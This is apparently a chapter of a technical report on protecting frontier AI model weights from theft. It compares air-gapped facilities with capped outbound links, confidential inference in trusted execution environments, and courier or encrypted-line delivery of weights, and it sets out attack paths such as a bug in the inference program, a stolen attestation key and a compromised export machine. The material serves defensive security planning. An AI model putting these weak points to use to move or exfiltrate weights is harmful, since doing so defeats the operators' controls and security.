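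| Commands for an agent's 50 tool calls | 10 KB | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

The table includes likelihoods because some developers pay for access to them as well as to the text. An isolated facility would do better not to offer them. Users could still send pictures in, since protecting the weights doesn't require a cap on the inward link. A low cap on the outward link makes it impractical to send pictures and video out.

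Checking makes streaming difficult. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. An ordinary chatbot shows the first words almost at once, but a facility that checks complete answers can't release anything until the end. If it instead checked and released the text in two-second pieces, the user would see part of the answer before the checker had seen the rest, and the operator couldn't take back a leak that became visible only later.

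Agents need little bandwidth but many round trips. If the outward link releases messages once a minute to hide their timing, 50 tool calls can add 50 minutes to a task. Agents also add a security risk, because an ordinary answer goes to a known user, while an agent that searches the web may send its queries to a site the thief controls. The operator could put common tools, such as a document library or a sandbox for running code, inside the facility, but anything that has to act on the outside world would remain slow.

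Frequent model updates are hard to reconcile with fixed software. A new model may need different inference software, and reviewers would have to approve the changes and possibly redo some proofs. Loading the weights would be quicker, since 2 terabytes would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit inward link. Even military customers want to change models. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, since the leading supplier may change every month.

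An operator could use such a facility to offer the public a slow, text-only service with modest demand. Adding streaming, pictures, agents and millions of customers would require loosening the restrictions that make the design secure.

### Confidential inference on connected servers

Another approach leaves the servers connected and protects the weights inside the processors. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to do this with trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Even the operating system and the cloud company's administrators can't read it. The paper assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE.

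The weights and a user's question reach the TEE in these steps:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in storage, which can be less secure than the TEE because the files are unreadable without the key.
2. The cloud company's server starts the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights through a single, predefined channel.
3. The hardware produces a signed attestation document. It contains hashes of the software in the TEE and a temporary public key.
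4. A key management system checks the document. If the software is the approved version, the system encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the TEE.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
6. The user's device checks an attestation document too, then encrypts the question so that only the TEE can read it. The answer returns in the same way.

A simpler version lets the cloud company decrypt the question and forward it. This still protects the weights, but not the user's privacy from the company.

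Confidential computing can work at the scale of consumer products. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes private AI services from Apple, Meta and Google, including one that handles WhatsApp messages. These services aim to keep users' data from the companies themselves, so they do not show that the method would stop a state from stealing a frontier model. VentureBeat cites an industry survey in which 18 percent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were testing it.

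A large model is harder to protect because it doesn't fit on one processor. The reference model needs at least 11 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device, and their paper doesn't cover the connections between GPUs. An attacker who could read the traffic on those connections might learn a lot about the model. Nvidia's Rubin system, the subject of VentureBeat's article, extends encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, which would cover the reference model.

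### What each approach has to trust

In a confidential inference system, the owner of the weights trusts the processor's maker, the program in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and the system that releases the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give examples of how each can fail. Someone who steals the key the hardware uses to sign attestation documents can pretend to have a genuine TEE and request the key to the weights. An attacker who hacks an administrator's account may be able to change the rules of the key release system. An attacker might also restart an old version of the program with a known flaw if the owner forgot to remove it from the approved list.

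The program in the TEE is the most direct target, since it reads every question and holds the decrypted weights. An attacker who finds a bug in how it reads questions could make it send the weights out through its ordinary channel. Attestation wouldn't help, because it only shows that the approved program started, and that program has the bug. On a server with an unrestricted 100-gigabit connection, the theft would take less than three minutes.

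The paper uses the threat model of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that aims to make attacks economically or logically unviable. This goal is reasonable against most criminals, but less reassuring against the attacker in the SL5 draft, who may be able to tamper with the hardware before delivery.

RAND's design relies more on the building's physical security. Its diodes work even if the processors have flaws, and a cap limits the damage if the inference program fails. But the owner has to trust the people who can enter the building and the companies that supplied the equipment. Someone who reached the GPUs might be able to read the weights directly unless the processors also encrypt their memory.

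The two approaches protect against different failures, so they combine well. RAND's 2024 measures for SL4 already include both hardware limits on output and, when available, confidential computing. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) also presents confidential computing as one part of a larger security system.

| Failure | Diodes, partitions and a cap | Confidential inference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
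| Hacked server outside the protected area | Can't reach the weights directly | Sees only encrypted weights | Neither access nor readable weights |
| Bug in the inference program | Theft limited by the cap | Theft at the speed of the connection | Theft limited by the cap |
| Stolen attestation key | No effect on the diodes | May release the weights' key | Thief still has to get the weights out |
| Intruder next to the GPUs | May read the weights | Needs an attack on the hardware | Needs entry and an attack on the hardware |
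| Weights hidden in an answer | Replay can detect most of it | Not covered | Replay can detect most of it |

Fixed software makes confidential computing simpler because the key system has to recognise only one approved version, so old versions can't accumulate on its list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a general-purpose loader that can run different models, which would let an operator replace the weights more often than the software. For SL4 and SL5, they conclude that the key system has to run inside the TEE. They also suggest keeping a key system offline until a machine needs to load the weights, which would be easier in a facility that rarely restarts.

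Complete privacy for users is harder to provide. If a user's device encrypts a question for the TEE, the checking partition can't read the question and the release partition can't read the answer. A compromised program could then send out encrypted pieces of the weights instead of an answer. The operator could decrypt the text at the checks, which is probably acceptable to an agency that runs its own facility. Hiding the text from the operator as well would require running the checks in their own TEEs, with software that users could verify.

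Software for tying weights to particular hardware is also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a standard for this from the company OPAQUE. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence, so the company hasn't yet shown that the method works with real chips.

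## Delivering weights to another site: Los Alamos and encrypted media

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, for national security research. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet, so OpenAI had to bring the weights to New Mexico. Most models have to run somewhere other than where they were trained, and an isolated inference facility needs the same kind of delivery. This is the only transfer in which a complete copy of the weights leaves on purpose. A slow link or a strict file format can't protect that copy, so the sender has to secure the copy itself.

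### The briefcases at Los Alamos

OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a similar model. Researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it.

Los Alamos received OpenAI's o3 model. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox report, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. This appears to be the only public description of the journey. It doesn't specify the storage devices, whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights, who held any keys or what happened to the briefcases afterwards.

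Los Alamos National Laboratory's computing director told Vox that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming. In August 2025, the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research, which cut off several other scientific projects. It planned two more AI supercomputers for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. After a year of the partnership, the laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased.

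Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes instead of an accessible network, so carrying weights by hand fits its existing practice. After delivery, however, the security of the weights depends more on the laboratory's staff and network than on OpenAI's.

### What the SL5 draft allows

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows no network link between Weight Enclaves, so any transfer above an enclave's outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. With a cap of 10 kilobits per second, every delivery of a large model would need a courier.

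Small messages seem to be allowed, because each enclave has a capped link to the wider research network. One enclave could use that network to send another a 256-bit key, which takes 26 milliseconds at 10 kilobits per second. The receiving enclave could confirm a delivery the same way.

The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on the media but doesn't define them. It also has no chapter on media protection, the part of NIST's catalogue that covers labelling, storing, transporting and wiping media. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to also apply most controls from existing high-security standards, which would probably fill this gap.

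RAND's 2024 measures for SL5 are much stricter about media than the SL5 draft. Under RAND's limits, delivering the reference model would take 100 devices and 40 months, longer than most models stay in use. A company following those measures would have to make an exception for every delivery, while the SL5 draft includes a standard way to deliver weights.

### Sending an encrypted drive

A delivery between two enclaves could work like this:

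1. Two authorised people approve the delivery. A machine inside the sending enclave creates a random 256-bit key, divides the weights into pieces and encrypts them.
2. The machine calculates a hash of each encrypted piece, signs the list of hashes and writes everything to a drive.
3. Two couriers carry the drive in a sealed case. Everyone who takes charge of it signs a log.
4. The receiving site checks the seals and reports that the drive has arrived. The sending site then releases the key by another route.
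5. The receiving enclave checks the signature and the hashes before it decrypts anything.
6. The sending site picks a random number, and the receiving enclave returns a hash of that number combined with the decrypted weights. The enclave can calculate the right answer only if it has the complete model.
7. The receiving site destroys the drive, and both sites delete the key.

If the sending site holds back the key until the drive arrives, a thief who steals the drive on the road gets only encrypted data. The site can delete the key as soon as the couriers report the loss.

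The key can travel over the research network if the sending site encrypts it for the receiving processors. Thiergart and colleagues require each AI processor in an enclave to have a built-in identity and a protected key store that the rest of the server can't read. The weights could then stay encrypted until they reach the processors. Alternatively, two people could carry the key in halves, A and B, where

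K = A ⊕ B

The sender picks A at random and calculates B from A and the key K. Neither half alone reveals anything about the key, so a thief would have to rob both people holding the halves as well as the couriers.

The machine that writes the drive is probably the weakest point. At 4.5 gigabytes per second, the speed of the drive in Dong and colleagues' test, it could copy out the reference model in just over seven minutes, 3.6 million times as fast as under a 10-kilobit-per-second cap. An attacker who controlled the machine could write the weights unencrypted or encrypt them with a known key. The owner should keep the machine disconnected between deliveries. A second device from a different supplier could also encrypt everything again before it reaches the drive.

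The drive could also endanger the receiving site. Every modern drive contains a small processor with its own software, and someone who swapped or altered the drive on the way could use it to attack the computer that reads it. The receiving site could read the drive on a separate machine and pass the contents into the enclave through an inward diode.

A thief might also copy the drive and return it without breaking the seals. The hashes would still match, so nobody would know. The copy is useless without the key, but the thief could keep it and try to steal the key or break the encryption later.

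### The speed of a courier

If a courier takes 12 hours to deliver the reference model, the average rate is

16 trillion bits / 43,200 seconds ≈ 370 megabits per second

Moving a petabyte on the same trip averages 185 gigabits per second, faster than any diode on sale. It would take 34 drives of 30 terabytes each. At 4.5 gigabytes per second, each drive would take nearly two hours to fill and another two to read. If all the drives are filled and read in parallel, this lowers the average to about 142 gigabits per second.

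Delay limits couriers more than volume does. A 10-gigabit line delivers 2 terabytes in 27 minutes, while a courier needs half a day even for a small correction to the model. If approvals and checks take another 12 hours, the average transfer rate for the reference model falls to 185 megabits per second.

Handling becomes the main cost when a developer has many sites or updates its models often. The next table assumes that two couriers travel 12 hours each way, that a full-time courier works 2,000 hours a year, and that one delivery in 10,000 goes missing. The last figure is only a guess. With n deliveries and a chance p of losing each, the chance of losing at least one is

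1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Sites and updates | Deliveries a year | Full-time couriers | Chance of losing a drive in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, every three months | 4 | 0.1 | 0.04% |
| 10 sites, monthly | 120 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 10 sites, weekly | 520 | 12 | 5% |
| 50 sites, weekly | 2,600 | 62 | 23% |
| 10 sites, daily | 3,650 | 88 | 31% |

A large developer could afford weekly deliveries to ten sites. Armed guards and the staff who prepare and check the drives would add to the cost. Daily deliveries would be difficult even for a wealthy company, because some drives would probably go missing every few years. Losing an encrypted drive doesn't mean losing the weights, but the company would have to investigate each case as a possible theft.

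### A long-distance line with two encryptors

An inline network encryptor is a device that encrypts everything passing from a site to an outside line. Thiergart and colleagues base their requirement for two such devices in series at each end of a line, from different manufacturers, on an NSA principle called the Rule of Two. Someone who taps the line sees

E₂(E₁(M))

where M is the message and E₁ and E₂ are the two layers of encryption. To read M, the attacker has to get through both. If each device has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, the chance that both do is 0.01 percent, provided the flaws are independent. They might not be, since two manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same software library.

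The devices must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a standard for encryption modules. Governments and their contractors can also buy encryptors with the NSA's Type 1 certification, a higher standard. One of the draft's open questions is whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers it describes.

Staff could load the first keys by hand at both ends. The devices would then agree on new keys every hour or so and delete the old ones, so someone who seized a device couldn't use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Because the line works in both directions, the receiver can request missing packets and easily prove integrity and receipt by returning a hash of the complete file as soon as it arrives.

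The encryptors should fail closed, meaning the line stops if either device breaks. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time, a pair in series is down for about 17 hours a year. A second pair in parallel could reduce that to about two minutes, but it would give attackers two more devices to target at that end. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide this backup.

The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance line can be safe from a leading state, even with several encryptors in series. It calls for analysis of this question, and new evidence could change its requirements. For now, any enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must run through a protected distribution system, a guarded or alarmed cable route, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly practical across a country.

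Stronger encryption wouldn't stop a compromised machine from using a 10-gigabit line to send the weights to a less well-guarded site. Encryptors keep outsiders from reading the traffic, but they encrypt and forward whatever the enclave sends. A drive also bypasses the outbound cap, but people have to prepare and carry each one, while a line is always there. It would be safer to connect the line only for an approved delivery and physically disconnect it afterwards.

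### A one-way link into the receiving site

A diode at the receiving site allows a delivery to come in without giving the weights already there a way out. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe a design for small AI terminals in places such as clinics and banks. Each terminal runs its own model and receives data through a diode or a receive-only radio or satellite link. The design isn't meant for data centres, but its method of receiving data would suit one:

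1. The sender encrypts and signs each packet.
2. The terminal checks the signature and discards any packet that fails, before other software tries to interpret the contents.
3. A person at the terminal provides the decryption key by showing a phone screen to a camera. The key never crosses the link that carries the data.
4. The terminal keeps the key only in temporary memory and deletes it after decrypting the data.

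An authorised employee could bring the key to a data centre on a card or a dedicated device rather than an ordinary phone. Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge that malicious software on the phone could capture the key and send it elsewhere.

Checking signatures first protects the receiver's complex software from attacks such as packets that exploit a bug in a decoder, files that expand until they fill the memory, and false updates that replace the model's weights. The small program that checks the signatures still has to handle hostile data, so it needs especially careful inspection.

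Srinivasan and Vasu argue formally that a remote attacker can't compromise such a terminal. An attack needs a channel that the attacker can write to, that the terminal reads and that the attacker can reach from a distance. They conclude that no channel has all three properties. This conclusion follows partly from their definitions, because they class anyone with a suitable radio transmitter, which a state could well have, as a physical attacker, even if the transmitter is far away.

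The argument is weaker for a diode fed by an ordinary network. An attacker who takes over a computer on the sending side can put packets into the diode from anywhere in the world, and only the signature check stops them. An attacker who steals the signing key, or the hardware used to make the terminal, could get past that check too. Srinivasan and Vasu assume that the transmitter's operator is trustworthy and that nobody tampered with the terminal during manufacture.

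For model weights, the sending end is the bigger problem. A diode protects the receiving enclave, but a fast link out of the sending enclave would exceed that enclave's outbound cap. The owner could instead carry an encrypted drive to a separate distribution centre that never receives the key. The centre could send the encrypted weights to ten sites at once, replacing ten long courier trips with one short one. Read strictly, the SL5 draft would probably forbid this, because not all of the transfer would use physical media.

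A satellite could reach more sites, but anyone in its coverage area could record the encrypted weights. Sending the reference model at 100 megabits per second would also take 44 hours, longer than a courier would take.

As with any diode, the sender has to include repair data. The enclave can confirm receipt or report damaged pieces through its own capped link.

| | Encrypted drive | Line with two encryptors | One-way link |
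|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Released after arrival, or carried in halves | Loaded at both ends and changed often | Brought separately by a person |
| Custody | Couriers with a signed log | Telecoms companies carry encrypted traffic | Telecoms companies or a satellite operator, up to the receiver |
| Proof of integrity | Signed list of hashes | Hashes and checks on every packet | Signature on every packet, and hashes |
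| Proof of receipt | Returned over the capped link | Immediate, over the same line | Returned over the capped link |
| Time for 2 TB | 12 hours or more | 27 minutes at 10 Gbps | About 30 minutes at 10 Gbps with 10% repair data |
| Main failures | Secret copying, a tampered drive or a compromised export machine | Recorded traffic, or a compromised machine at either end | Recorded traffic, a stolen signing key or a fast link out of the sending site |

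### If the encryption fails

All three routes rely on encryption, and its strength has become less certain. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reported on an "encryption firestorm" involving the US government and technology companies. A thief who records an encrypted model today can decrypt it if the encryption is broken later. The model will be less valuable by then but might still have dangerous capabilities.

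Quantum computers threaten key agreement more than data encryption. Srinivasan and Vasu note that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve method that protects keys in their design, and they recommend moving to ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. AES-256, which encrypts the data itself, would still have about 128 bits of security, so searching for the key would take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

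If weights travel on an encrypted drive and people carry the AES key by hand, the delivery doesn't depend on a key-agreement method. A thief has to get close to the drive to copy it, whereas an attacker can record every delivery over a telecoms line or satellite from a distance. The signature method must also remain secure, because an attacker who can forge signatures could send a site a sabotaged model.

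### Training over several sites

Some developers may want to train one model at several sites, for instance because no single site has enough electricity. Under the draft's rules, this is much harder than delivering a finished model. The reference model produces 4 terabytes of gradients about every ten seconds. If a courier had to carry them after each of the 350,000 steps in a training run, the run would take almost 960 years at one step a day.

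The sites would therefore have to train separately for long periods and combine their changes occasionally. With n sites that start from the same weights θ and make changes Δ₁ to Δₙ, the simplest method is to average the changes:

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

With one exchange a day, each site would take about 8,640 steps on its own. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test of low-communication training exchanged changes every 500 steps, about 17 times as often. The longer the sites train apart, the more their models diverge, and averaging them may produce a worse model than training together would.

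Travel adds another problem. Suppose four sites send their changes to one of the four, which combines them and returns the result. With 12-hour trips, the exchange takes at least 24 hours. If the other sites wait for it after each day of training, their expensive processors stand idle half the time:

24 / (24 + 24) = 50 percent

Exchanging once a week would cut the idle time to 12.5 percent, but 40 days of training would then include only five or six exchanges. The sites could avoid idle time by training while the couriers travel, but each correction would then apply to a version of the model at least a day old. Daily exchanges would also need six deliveries a day, or 240 over 40 days of training.

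Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as one case that might work, with couriers synchronising the gradients once a day. They call the idea speculative and say that multi-site training may be infeasible under the draft. Reinforcement learning is a sensible candidate because its processors spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which sites can do separately.

Sending gradients would also take less space than sending all the attempts to one central trainer. A site with 10,000 GPUs could generate about 35 terabytes of attempts a day before compression, compared with 4 terabytes for a set of gradients. The attempts would still come from a model that was a day or more out of date. Some reinforcement learning methods partly tolerate this, but nobody appears to have published a test with delays this long.

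Frequent exchanges would also weaken security. Each shipment of combined changes needs the same protection as the model and requires the sending enclave to use its export machine. A compromised site could spread sabotage, because every other site would apply its changes. A signature proves where the changes came from but not that they are harmless.

Dividing the work into larger pieces would avoid most of these exchanges. A developer that used DeepSeek's method of combining specialist models could train each specialist at a different site and deliver the finished weights once. Ten specialists the size of the reference model would total 20 terabytes. That would fit on one 30-terabyte drive, but each site would need at least one drive. The first stage of training, which produces the specialists' common starting point, would still have to happen at one site.
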